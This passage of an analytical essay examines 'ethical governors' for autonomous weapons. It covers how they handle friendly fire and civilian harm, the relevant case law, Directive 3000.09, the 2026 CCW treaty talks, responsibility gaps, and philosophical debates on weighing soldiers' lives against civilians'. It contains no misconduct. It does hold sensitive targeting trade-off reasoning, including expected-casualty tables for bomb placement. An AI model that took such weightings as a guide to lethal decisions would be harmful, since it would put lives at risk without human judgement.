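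The prototype's "carnage" total puts friendly and civilian casualties together, and the governor uses that total twice. It first compares release positions, then checks the best one against a limit. The second use is no worse for civilians than a separate civilian limit would be. If F is the expected number of friendly casualties, C the number of civilian ones and L the limit, then

F + C ≤ L implies C ≤ L.

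Counting friendly forces may make the governor refuse a lawful attack, but it can't let through more civilian harm than the same limit would allow for civilians alone. (The limit itself could still be too high for the law.)

The legal problem arises when the governor compares positions. Suppose one position for a bomb would kill four friendly soldiers and no civilians, and another would kill three civilians and no soldiers. The governor selects the second because three is less than four. On the broader view of military advantage, that could be lawful if three civilian deaths were not excessive in relation to destroying the mortar and sparing the soldiers. On the narrower view, destroying the mortar alone would have to justify the three deaths. The prototype makes neither check. An investigator who found only the figure 3 in its records could not tell whether soldiers or civilians had been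 at risk.

Separate limits for friendly and civilian casualties would avoid this problem, as long as the governor tested the civilian figure against the military advantage.

The governor should also reduce the expected advantage when an attack would kill friendly troops. If destroying the mortar crew would save three soldiers and the bomb would kill four, the attack may offer little or no military advantage, and even one civilian death would be hard to justify. The prototype can't account for this because a target's necessity level stays the same wherever the bomb lands.

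### Rules of engagement and discipline

Most legal protection against friendly fire comes from orders. Rules of engagement can require an IFF query, forbid firing across a boundary or require a ground commander's consent for a strike near his troops. Armed forces can punish soldiers who disobey them.

In April 2002, the US pilot Harry Schmidt dropped a 500-pound bomb on Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar, Afghanistan, killing four and wounding eight. He had mistaken their gunfire for an attack on US aircraft, and he dropped the bomb even though a controller had told him to hold fire. The Air Force charged him with manslaughter but later dropped the criminal case. In 2004 it found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700.

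Convictions are rare, though. After American fighters shot down the two Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994, only one officer, a member of the AWACS crew, stood trial, and the court-martial acquitted him.

A governor could enforce an order to hold fire more reliably than the threat of punishment does, if the order reached it. But the threat of a court-martial can't deter a robot, so discipline has to apply to the people who write its rules, load its maps and switch off its prohibitions.

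### Smith v Ministry of Defence

In 2013, the UK Supreme Court considered whether soldiers and their families could sue over a lack of equipment to prevent friendly fire. On 25 March 2003, near Basra in Iraq, one British Challenger 2 tank fired on another after its crew mistook hot spots on a thermal sight for people near a bunker. Two soldiers died. The family of one, Corporal Stephen Allbutt, and two injured men sued the Ministry of Defence for negligence.

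They argued that the ministry should have fitted the tanks with devices to identify friendly vehicles and equipment to help crews work out where they were. They also complained of inadequate training in recognising vehicles. The equipment claims resemble the argument for giving a governor IFF and reliable position data.

The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the claims without a trial. It relied on combat immunity, a doctrine that bars negligence claims over what soldiers do in active operations against an enemy. It also argued that a duty of care would not be fair, just and reasonable. The Supreme Court let the claims go ahead by four votes to three. The majority refused to extend combat immunity to planning and preparation away from the fighting. Lord Hope reasoned that people choosing equipment or training crews have time to think, unlike soldiers in battle.

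The court decided only that the claims could go to trial, not that the ministry had been negligent or had a duty to buy any particular device. The majority warned trial judges against imposing duties that were unrealistic or would interfere with military operations. Lord Mance, dissenting, feared the "judicialisation of war".

The human rights claims concerned other soldiers, killed by roadside bombs in lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers. The court held unanimously that these soldiers were within the UK's jurisdiction under the European Convention on Human Rights, even though they died in Iraq. By the same narrow majority, it allowed claims under Article 2, the right to life, to go to trial. The majority thought Article 2 was unlikely to cover high-level policy or decisions in combat, but might cover some decisions in between. The tank claims were in negligence only, so the case did not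 decide whether a state can breach Article 2 by failing to protect soldiers from friendly fire.

The reasoning in *Smith* could matter more for autonomous weapons than for tanks. A tank gunner decides under fire whether a hot spot is an enemy, and combat immunity probably covers that decision. With an autonomous weapon, engineers and planners make much of the decision months earlier, with time to think, when they choose the identification threshold, the training images and how the weapon should treat a missing IFF reply. If British courts follow *Smith*, making these decisions before combat could leave the ministry more exposed to negligence claims. A judge might still treat a decision not to buy transponders for every soldier as a matter of budgets and policy.

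American soldiers are much less able to sue. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), service members generally cannot sue the federal government for injuries arising from their service. Suing the manufacturer is difficult too. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993), families of Marines killed by an American missile in the Gulf War alleged that a manufacturing defect had sent it off course. A federal court dismissed the case.

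### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). One of its stated purposes is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The original 2012 version, as quoted by DefenceTalk, defines these as the use of force that damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets", including unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

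The lost patrol clearly fits this definition, since nobody intended to attack it. The squad behind the barn is a less clear case, because the bomb would harm people who were not its target, but the phrase "unacceptable levels" implies that some harm to bystanders is acceptable. If the commander of friendly troops had approved a strike near them, it would probably not be an unintended engagement, but a strike launched without considering their presence probably would be.

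The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator, and a drone without a radio link could only stop. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The policy section does not name friendly forces, so detailed protection for them depends mainly on the safety rules and the rules of engagement.

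Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if later changes to its software, the enemy's countermeasures or the intended environment take it substantially outside what the officials approved. The new review could catch an important cause of friendly fire, such as switching a drone from operating deep in enemy territory to operating at a crowded friendly base.

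But this senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed ships by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. Air-defence systems like the Patriot and Aegis, which were involved in the Tornado and *Gettysburg* incidents, largely fall into these exempt groups. Exempt weapons still need testing and ordinary approval, but the friendly-fire record of these systems is a reason to give them at least as much attention as weapons that require the review.

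Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes the 2023 version as its first major update. The 2023 version still appears to be in force in December 2026. Officials and analysts still disagree about its terms, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, recommends updating the definitions.

The recent changes are organisational. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a new manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has now set deadlines for working out the details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command could write common rules for protecting friendly forces, but creating one does not change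 the directive.

### The 2026 treaty talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus and one objection can block them. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. It instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. A campaign group had counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating binding rules.

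Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted a set of elements on 4 September that is the closest thing to a draft treaty. An earlier version, the *Rolling text* (2025), does not mention friendly forces. It applies proportionality and precautions to autonomous weapons and specifically prohibits attacks on civilians. Its closest reference to friendly fire is a recommendation to reduce "the risk of unintended engagements" through understandable controls, instructions and training.

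The experts changed the text before adopting it. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, the chair describes the main revisions, which included removing a disputed paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. None of these revisions concerned friendly forces.

The 2025 draft would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. It also includes timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism. These measures could help protect friendly troops as well as civilians if the weapons shared a software flaw.

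The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stronger rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The proposal is meant to protect civilians and soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ban would also help the lost patrol, since it would rule out a robot that attacks men on foot after classifying them as enemy infantry. It would not help the crew of a friendly tank, and it might not save the squad behind the barn, because a drone could lawfully target the mortar itself.

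The definition adopted in September could also affect governors, because it treats weapons and other equipment "operating together" as a single system if the whole can find, choose and lethally attack a target without an operator's involvement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that sensors and data systems might fall within this wording just because they can contribute to an attack, and so might need legal review. On that reading, reviewers might have to examine the blue force tracking network together with the drone that uses it. That would be a lot of work, but reviewing the drone alone could miss the most likely reason for it to hit friendly forces.

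### Who is responsible when the machine errs

Arkin's team built the responsibility advisor to answer Sparrow's objection that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a fully autonomous weapon does. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would make mistakes, and they can't foresee everything a learning system will do. The commander sent the weapon but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting justly requires someone who can answer for the deaths.

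This argument is about war crimes, and killing one's own soldiers by mistake is not usually a war crime, so the argument applies less strongly to friendly fire. It still matters because an army has to decide whom to discipline, and a dead soldier's family will want to know whose decision led to the death.

Officially, people remain responsible. Under Directive 3000.09, this includes responsibility for developing and using the AI. The 2025 draft from the treaty talks states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". But assigning responsibility to a commander doesn't show that he deserves blame. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon.

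A commander can be responsible for accepting a risk even if he did not choose the target. Suppose he sets the identification threshold at 95 percent, the certainty figures are accurate, and every target barely meets the threshold. In 200 attacks, the weapon will attack about ten people or vehicles that are not the enemy. He can't reasonably claim to be surprised by these errors, even though he can't predict which attacks will be mistaken. Whether he deserves blame depends on why he accepted the risk, what he knew about friendly positions and whether he had a safer option. We judge the officer who fired artillery close to his own troops in Vietnam in much the same way. Trsek therefore seems right to argue that those who set the threshold are responsible, as long as they know what it implies where the weapon will operate.

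Who is responsible also depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who could fairly answer for it | Evidence investigators would need |
|---|---|---|
| A planner left the patrol off the map | The planner and anyone responsible for checking the map | The mission file and the patrol's orders |
| A commander lowered the threshold without a good reason | The commander | The old and new settings and the reason given |
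| Two officers overrode a refusal although they knew friends were nearby | Both officers | Their codes and the warning they saw |
| A manufacturer hid tests in which the software mislabelled allied trucks | The manufacturer's staff | The test results and what the army received |
| A flaw appeared that careful testing would not have found | Possibly nobody | The test history and the weapon's sensor data |

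The last row is a real responsibility gap, though armies already face something like it when a shell from a well-tested batch falls short. The gap is more serious with machine-learning systems, because their failures are harder to foresee and can affect many weapons at once. Compensation need not depend on finding somebody to blame. The UK already pays for injuries and deaths caused by military service without proof of fault. A payment won't satisfy a family that wants an explanation, so governors should record the evidence behind every decision and, where possible, transmit it before an expendable drone destroys itself.

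Blame can also spread so widely that no one seems to deserve much of it. An engineer may have used too few pictures of allied trucks, a tester may have skipped dusty conditions, and a commander may have trusted the certificate. Naming one official who must certify the whole system would help, if that person had the power to refuse.

The opposite danger is that an army blames whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person absorbs the blame for a system he barely controlled. For example, an operator might type his name to accept responsibility, then have ten seconds to stop an attack while his screen wrongly shows an enemy. It would be unfair to punish him just because he typed his name, since he had neither the information nor the time to prevent the mistake.

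## Whether a machine should weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'

Suppose an enemy machine-gun crew in a farmyard has trapped two friendly soldiers behind a barn. A family of three is hiding in the farmhouse on the other side of the yard. A drone overhead could destroy the gun with its only bomb by dropping it on the barn side of the crew, which would endanger the soldiers, or on the house side, which would endanger the family. If the drone holds its fire, the crew will probably kill the soldiers.

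Assume that each person near the bomb has a 30 percent chance of dying, that each soldier has a 60 percent chance of dying if the drone does nothing, and that the machine gun doesn't threaten the family. The expected deaths are then:

| Choice | Soldiers | Civilians | Total with equal weights | Total if soldiers count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the barn side | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Bomb the house side | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
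| Hold fire | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A governor that minimises the total chooses the barn side if soldiers and civilians are weighted equally. It chooses the house side if a soldier counts twice as much as a civilian, or anything above 1.5 times as much. A rule that gives civilians strict priority never endangers them when another choice would not, so it leads to the barn side, as equal weights do.

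Equal weights and strict priority give different answers if the family is in the cellar, where each person has only a 10 percent chance of dying. Equal weights then favour the house side, with 0.3 expected civilian deaths, over the barn side, with 0.6 expected soldiers' deaths. Strict priority still favours the barn side, and would do so even if the risk to each civilian were 1 percent and the choice avoided only 0.03 expected civilian deaths. That is hard to defend, and the main dispute is about how much extra danger soldiers should accept.

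### How preventing friendly fire can kill civilians

Suppose the army bans any attack with a friendly soldier inside the weapon's radius. In the original case, with the family above ground, the ban rules out the barn side. A governor with equal weights now chooses the house side, because 0.9 is less than 1.2.

Over 100 identical engagements, the governor without the ban would kill an average of 60 friendly soldiers. With the ban, it would kill no friendly soldiers but 90 civilians. If the army also forbade attacks that endanger civilians, the drone would always hold its fire, and the enemy would kill 120 soldiers. Either version of the ban would prevent all friendly-fire deaths, but more people would die in total than without a ban.

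The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) describes the central question of military ethics as whether to place the risk on soldiers, on civilians or on the mission. To judge whether a governor works, an army should therefore count civilian deaths and deaths from enemy fire as well as deaths from friendly fire.

### What a state owes its soldiers

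The best-known case for favouring soldiers comes from the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin. In 2005 they ranked the people a state should protect when it fights terrorists. They put the state's own civilians first, then foreign civilians in territory it effectively controls, then its own soldiers, and then foreign civilians outside its control.

In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) argue in part that a soldier is still a citizen, whom the state has a duty to protect. They imagine a soldier asking what justifies the danger of his mission, and argue that the state must have a compelling answer. This matters especially for conscripts, who did not choose the danger. They also compare two countries whose treatment of their enemies is equally lawful, although one uses its own soldiers as cannon fodder. An ethical theory is incomplete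 if it implies no difference between the two countries.

They are right about that, and a governor built only around the laws of war would have the same gap, because legal proportionality doesn't count friendly soldiers. But the comparison shows only that soldiers' lives should count, not that they should count for more than the family's.

For that, Kasher and Yadlin rely on effective control. They argue that a state isn't responsible for the mixing of fighters and civilians in an area it doesn't control, and that the fighters who hide among civilians bear most of the blame. On this view, the governor could choose the house side if the farm were in enemy territory, but not if the army controlled the farm. The governor would need a reliable map of who controlled each area, and control can change within an hour near a front line.

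The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer criticised this view in 2009, then exchanged letters with Kasher and Yadlin in The New York Review of Books. Kasher and Yadlin denied holding that soldiers' safety always comes before that of enemy civilians. They said the army must try hard to reduce civilian harm, and pointed to leaflets and more than 150,000 warning phone calls in Gaza, but they argued that these efforts need not put soldiers in danger.

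Margalit and Walzer replied that an attacking army never has effective control of the place it is attacking, since otherwise it would not need to attack. Warning civilians is not enough. When US forces in Vietnam told civilians to leave areas about to become "free fire zones", some stayed because they were old or sick, were looking after relatives, feared looters or had nowhere to go. An army has to find out who is still there, which usually means putting soldiers at risk.

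The philosopher Jeff McMahan raises a further objection in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* (2010). He imagines that his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. Her special duty to protect her son doesn't give him permission to harm them. In the same way, a state's duty to its soldiers can't give them permission to shift danger onto civilians. This seems right, and it applies at least as strongly to software that the state has programmed to shift the danger.

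### What soldiers owe civilians

Margalit and Walzer think soldiers should take as much care with enemy civilians as with their own. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* describes their example, in which the armed group Hezbollah captures an Israeli kibbutz and hides among the people there. Those people are Israeli citizens in one version and foreign volunteers in another. Margalit and Walzer argue that the rescuers should accept the same risks to avoid killing either group.

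One objection is that no state protects foreigners as carefully as its own citizens. In a later exchange with Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, Margalit and Walzer accepted this for health care, policing and much else, but their claim covers only the harm that soldiers themselves cause when they attack. It applies to the farmyard because a governor that rejects the house side only avoids bombing the family, rather than rescuing them.

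McMahan agrees that soldiers should usually take the greater risk, but thinks Margalit and Walzer give mostly poor reasons for it. They say soldiers must bear the danger because they have the training and the capacity to injure people. McMahan argues that taking the risk is part of the job, as for firefighters and lifeguards. Suppose a police officer can stop a gang from beating somebody in two ways. One is safe for the officer but gives the victim a minor injury, and the other gives the officer an even smaller injury. The officer should accept the injury, but a passer-by with no duty to intervene could choose the method that is safe for himself. McMahan thinks most conscripts have the officer's duty too, provided the conscription is just.

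He also argues that people who benefit from an attack should bear its risks before bystanders do. In his example, a government is about to kill 50 of 100 prisoners, chosen at random. Rescuers can save them in a way that kills five of the prisoners, or in a way that kills five bystanders. They should choose the first way, because it raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50 to 95 percent, whereas the bystanders have nothing to gain.

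McMahan's prisoners are civilians, but the same reasoning applies to the soldiers behind the barn. A bomb on the barn side cuts each soldier's risk of death from 60 percent to 30 percent, so both would want the drone to drop it. A bomb on the house side raises each family member's risk from zero to 30 percent to protect somebody else. This is a good reason to prefer the barn side even if soldiers' and civilians' lives are equally valuable.

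If the barn side is impossible, the choice is harder. The drone can kill an average of 0.9 civilians or let the enemy kill 1.2 soldiers. Most people think killing is worse than letting someone die, other things being equal. McMahan concludes that soldiers generally may not save people by killing an equal or slightly smaller number of innocent bystanders, so he would probably have the drone hold its fire.

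A simple total of expected deaths can't represent this view, because it counts deaths from the bomb and deaths from the machine gun equally. A designer could count each death from the bomb twice. The house side would then score 1.8 and holding fire 1.2, so the drone would hold its fire. But the barn side would also score 1.2, so the governor would rank that attack equal to holding fire, even though the attack would make the soldiers much safer. The extra weight should apply only to people whom the attack doesn't make safer.

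McMahan limits his discussion to soldiers fighting a just war, since he thinks soldiers with an unjust cause have no right to harm civilians at all. A governor can't help much in applying this distinction, because both armies would probably install it believing they were in the right. He also allows that an army may sometimes put more risk on civilians if it needs to preserve its soldiers to prevent a much greater wrong. A local governor would rarely know enough to apply this exception.

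### Counting soldiers and civilians equally

Others think soldiers and civilians should count about equally. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, identify the philosopher David Luban with the view that every life has the same value. The philosopher Thomas Hurka reaches a similar result for soldiers and enemy civilians, but by balancing two considerations against each other.

Hurka thinks a state may show some preference for its own people, and that a good commander feels a special responsibility for his troops, which includes protecting them from friendly fire. But soldiers accept a risk of death that civilians do not, especially if they volunteered. Hurka can't find a common scale for these considerations and judges that neither clearly outweighs the other. He therefore gives the lives of soldiers and enemy civilians roughly equal weight. Killing 101 civilians to save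 100 soldiers might be acceptable, but killing significantly more civilians than the soldiers saved is wrong.

On this view, the answer in the farmyard depends on which alternatives the governor compares. Compared with holding fire, attacking from the house side saves 1.2 soldiers and kills 0.9 civilians, which seems acceptable. Compared with attacking from the barn side, it saves only 0.6 more soldiers and kills 0.9 more civilians, or 1.5 civilians for each additional soldier saved, which probably isn't acceptable. A ban on friendly fire could therefore make an attack look proportionate just by removing the better option. A governor should compare the chosen attack with the options its rules have removed, and alert a commander if one of them would cause much less harm.

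Hurka would also let a state give its own civilians more weight than the enemy's. He compares this to a father who throws a grenade to save his daughter from an attacker, knowing that it will also kill a bystander. Many people would think the father acted permissibly. But a governor that followed this principle would have to guess people's nationality from the air. Mistakes would be common, and a program that valued people by nationality would be easy to abuse, so designers have good reason to leave the principle out.

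*Preferring One's Own Civilians* (2014) argues that some partiality is permissible, but that soldiers must accept at least a "non-trivial risk" to reduce harm to civilians, including foreign ones. A designer could turn this into a limit on the extra danger to each soldier, for example by having the governor protect civilians unless that added more than 10 percentage points to a soldier's risk. In the farmyard, bombing the barn side adds 30 points compared with bombing the house side, so the governor would bomb the house side. With a limit of 40 points, it would bomb the barn side. Both limits are plausible readings of "non-trivial", so somebody still has to choose the number.

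In the original farmyard case, the arguments for the barn side seem stronger. It causes the fewest expected deaths, the soldiers benefit from it, and accepting danger is part of their job. A soldier or his commander might also be able to consent by radio, while nobody can ask the family. When no such option exists, thoughtful people disagree, and an army should not treat one designer's choice of weight as settled.

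### Sending the robot closer

Margalit and Walzer give another example, which McMahan quotes. Soldiers come under fire from the roof of a building and could call for artillery that would destroy most of it. Margalit and Walzer think the soldiers should instead try to get close enough to see who is inside or to aim at the men on the roof. The dispute is difficult because getting close may kill the soldiers.

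A robot changes this, because it can often take the risk itself. Arkin writes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that robots could "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant". A small armed drone could fly into the farmyard and shoot the crew without endangering the soldiers or the family.

Suppose this takes long enough that each soldier has a 10 percent chance of dying in the meantime, and that the crew shoots down the small drone half the time. If it does, the larger drone bombs the barn side. The expected number of deaths is

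(2 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (1.8 × 0.3) = 0.47,

where 1.8 is the average number of soldiers still alive when the bomb falls. This is better than the 0.6 from bombing the barn side immediately, and it doesn't endanger the family.

The advantage disappears if the approach takes too long. If each soldier had a 30 percent chance of dying during the approach, the expected number of deaths would rise to 0.81. But a governor that could only choose between bombs would never consider this option. Letting the governor risk the robot's own position and survival may save more lives than carefully choosing a ratio between soldiers' and civilians' lives. Armies will be tempted to save expensive robots, so somebody should also set the number of expected deaths above which the robot must take the risk.

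### Why a machine perhaps should not decide

Some critics think software should not make this choice, whatever weights it uses. The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem, which software can help with, is choosing a weapon and aim point that reduce expected harm to civilians. The hard problem is deciding whether the remaining harm is worth the military advantage. Sharkey argues that no metric exists for this and that the decision requires human judgement.

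In the farmyard example, better data could improve the estimate of 30 percent, but no sensor could measure whether a soldier should count 1.4 or 1.6 times as much as a civilian. The bomb would go to the barn side at 1.4 and to the house side at 1.6. The prototype's designers made the same kind of choice in advance when they set its table of acceptable harm.

But a human commander cannot measure this either. If he bombs the side with the house, he has in effect given the soldiers more weight, whether or not he thinks of it that way. Sharkey's objection shows that a person has to supply the values, but not when he should do so. He could set them months earlier, with time to think and colleagues to criticise the decision, or on the day, when he can learn that one of the soldiers is already dying or that the family has left.

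Deciding on the day seems better if there is time and a radio link. The philosopher Peter Asaro goes further and argues that people must not give machines the authority to kill. He compares the judgement needed for a lawful killing with the human judgement needed for a fair trial. A table that somebody approved last year would not meet this standard, because nobody considered this family.

One practical response is to have the governor refer difficult cases to a person. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, objects that recognising a difficult moral question takes as much moral understanding as answering it. On this view, a machine whose moral judgement is unreliable can't be trusted to identify which cases to refer.

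This is a serious problem for moral questions in general, but less so for this one. A governor could refer to a human every attack in which one option endangers soldiers and another endangers civilians. To do that, it would need positions and blast estimates, but not moral understanding. The rule would miss some difficult cases and refer some easy ones, but it would cover the farmyard case. Without a radio link, the drone would have to hold its fire or follow a default that a commander had set before launch, and Asaro's objection would apply to that default.

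Sparrow's wider objection is that Arkin's governor treats ethics as a list of clear rules with a fixed order of importance. Moral judgements depend heavily on context and on what an action means, and Sparrow doubted in 2016 that a machine could make them without human-level intelligence. Language models can now discuss a case like the farmyard without anyone first turning morality into rules, so the objection is weaker against a learned system than against Arkin's prototype. But an army would find it harder to predict what a learned system would do in a new case, or to show a dead soldier's family why it acted as it did.

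### Respect and acting for the right reasons

A machine that always chose correctly might still act wrongly. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that anyone who deliberately harms another person, even in war, must treat that person as a human being and not just as part of a situation. Sparrow argues that this relationship is missing when a robot selects its target, because in a sense nobody has decided that this particular person should die.

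Sparrow acknowledges a weakness in the argument. If the robot is only a tool, the person who sent it is doing the killing, as with artillery or a missile. The charge of disrespect then depends on what people take the use of robots to express, which is partly a matter of convention. He thinks such conventions can still matter enough to justify a ban.

*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply with a similar title, argues that there is no real moral difference here between autonomous weapons and weapons that armies already use, and that choosing a weapon because it will kill fewer civilians is consistent with respecting people. That seems persuasive in the farmyard case. A father in the farmhouse would probably care much more whether the bomb hit his house than whether a person or a program had aimed it. He might still feel insulted to learn that an army had valued his children at half a soldier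 each, but he could feel the same if a human commander had made that judgment.

Nagel's principle also concerns deliberate harm to a person, so it applies most directly to the machine-gun crew. The soldiers and the family are not targets. They can reasonably demand that whoever chose the rules took their lives seriously, and using a governor is compatible with that demand.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, support the common aversion to autonomous weapons with two objections: nobody can fully codify moral judgement, and a machine can't act for the right reasons even if it always does the right thing. They compare such a machine to a racist who joins an army for the chance to kill people he hates. He might obey every rule and attack only lawful targets, but many people would still think it wrong to send him.

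A robot has no such hatred, so the comparison exaggerates what is wrong with it. A robot is more like a soldier who follows the rules and feels nothing. We might prefer a soldier who cared about the family, but if the indifferent one killed half as many people by mistake, most of us would choose him, particularly if we were in the farmhouse. Reasons matter morally, but it is hard to believe that they matter more than a large and reliable difference in the number of deaths.

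### Whether better than human is good enough

Arkin and his critics mainly disagree about whether that difference exists. Arkin asks only that robots behave better than soldiers, not perfectly. In the essay on noncombatants, he adds that if they did, there might be a moral duty to use them. He expects robots to take considerable time to meet this standard, and to meet it first in narrow, well-defined situations.

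Sparrow thinks human soldiers' actual conduct is arguably the wrong standard for judging a robot. If one soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters, he can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. We require soldiers never to kill civilians this way, although some do. On this argument, an army should not deploy a robot if it expects the robot to break the rules, even if human soldiers break them more often.

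Sparrow is clearly right about the soldier when the killing is deliberate. But a robot's misidentification is usually more like an artillery shell that lands short. Armies know that some shells will land short, and they still use artillery when the alternatives are worse. Requiring perfection would rule out artillery, and probably soldiers too, since people also make honest mistakes. It still makes sense to expect an army to fix a known fault when it could easily do so, however badly humans perform.

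Arkin's standard has a different problem when both soldiers and civilians are at risk. Suppose these were the deaths in 100 comparable engagements:

| | Friendly soldiers | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Robots with a governor | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The robots kill fewer people overall than humans do, and far fewer friendly soldiers, but more civilians. They are worse than humans by Arkin's own test, which mainly concerns protecting noncombatants. A general concerned only with friendly fire would call them a great success. The claim that they are "better than human" is therefore incomplete unless the army reports deaths in each group separately or openly accepts trading civilians' lives for soldiers'.

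Robots should also be compared with soldiers who have the same position data and warnings, since an army that could afford a governor could give these to its soldiers too. If ordinary crews hit friends in 4 percent of engagements, crews with the new data in 1 percent and robots in 2 percent, the robots would do better than ordinary crews but hit friends twice as often as the crews the army could realistically use instead. Human judgement can fail, as Ramos's account of his platoon's mistake shows, but it may work better with a governor than without one.

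Sparrow accepted that robots might reliably identify warships, aircraft or tanks in a defined area, perhaps better than people can, but he thought their use against infantry or insurgents in towns was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. Part of the difference is that civilians are rarely near targets such as submarines. Friendly fire remains a risk at sea, however, because an enemy submarine may look much like an ally's.

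Arkin supported a moratorium on these weapons until they could meet international standards, which is consistent with his claim that robots could become better than soldiers. That possibility is a reason to research and test them, but putting them into combat requires evidence that they have become better.

### Whether safer weapons make war easier

If a governor makes each attack safer, an army may respond by attacking more often. If the governor cuts the proportion of attacks that hit friendly forces from 2 percent to 1 percent, friendly fire falls only if the army makes fewer than twice as many attacks. An army that used to make 100 strikes close to its own troops might trust the governor and make 300, and it would then hit its own troops three times on average instead of twice.

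That could still be worthwhile if the extra strikes saved soldiers' lives. But civilians near the targets would face three times as many attacks, so the governor would have to reduce their risk per attack by two-thirds to keep their total risk the same.

Sparrow makes a broader version of this argument about going to war. Leaders may use force more readily if their own soldiers won't be killed, and they may patrol more aggressively in peacetime if no pilot is at risk. The 1999 war in Kosovo gives this some support, though the aircraft had pilots. McMahan describes how the deaths of 18 US soldiers in Somalia became a political liability, and how the US government then gave almost absolute priority to avoiding casualties among its own troops. NATO bombed Kosovo from high altitude, lost nobody in the campaign, and killed more civilians than it would have if it had accepted more danger to its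 pilots.

Kosovo shows how a strong wish to protect soldiers can change the way a country fights, even without autonomous weapons. It does not show that NATO would have stayed out if it had expected losses. An intervention that put few of its soldiers at risk may also have been better than none, since the war was meant to protect Albanian civilians.

In the 2007 survey from Arkin's project, 69 percent of respondents thought that robots would make wars easier to start. This suggests that the worry was common among people who chose to take an online survey about military robots, who may differ from everybody else. It doesn't show that they were right, since most had no special knowledge of how governments decide to go to war. The figure also concerns robots in general, so it doesn't show how much a governor would add to the effect.

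A better test would compare crises in which leaders had weapons that spared their own soldiers with similar crises in which they didn't. There are few such crises, and countries that buy these weapons may already be more willing to fight. Arkin lists the lower threshold for war among the objections to his work and says there are good answers to it, but doesn't give them in that essay.

One reasonable answer is that the objection applies to many things besides autonomous weapons, as Sparrow accepts. Body armour and battlefield medicine also make war less dangerous for the side that has them, and few people would withhold them from soldiers for that reason. But autonomous weapons choose targets, which body armour doesn't do, and a weapon that shifts danger from soldiers to civilians while making leaders more willing to fight could do much more harm than armour that only protects its wearer.

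Armies can measure whether commanders order more strikes near friendly troops or civilians after installing an ethical governor, though they can't easily measure whether it has made a government more willing to go to war. They should report the number of strikes and the total deaths in each group along with the error rate per strike. If they published only the rate, readers wouldn't know if strikes had tripled while the rate improved.
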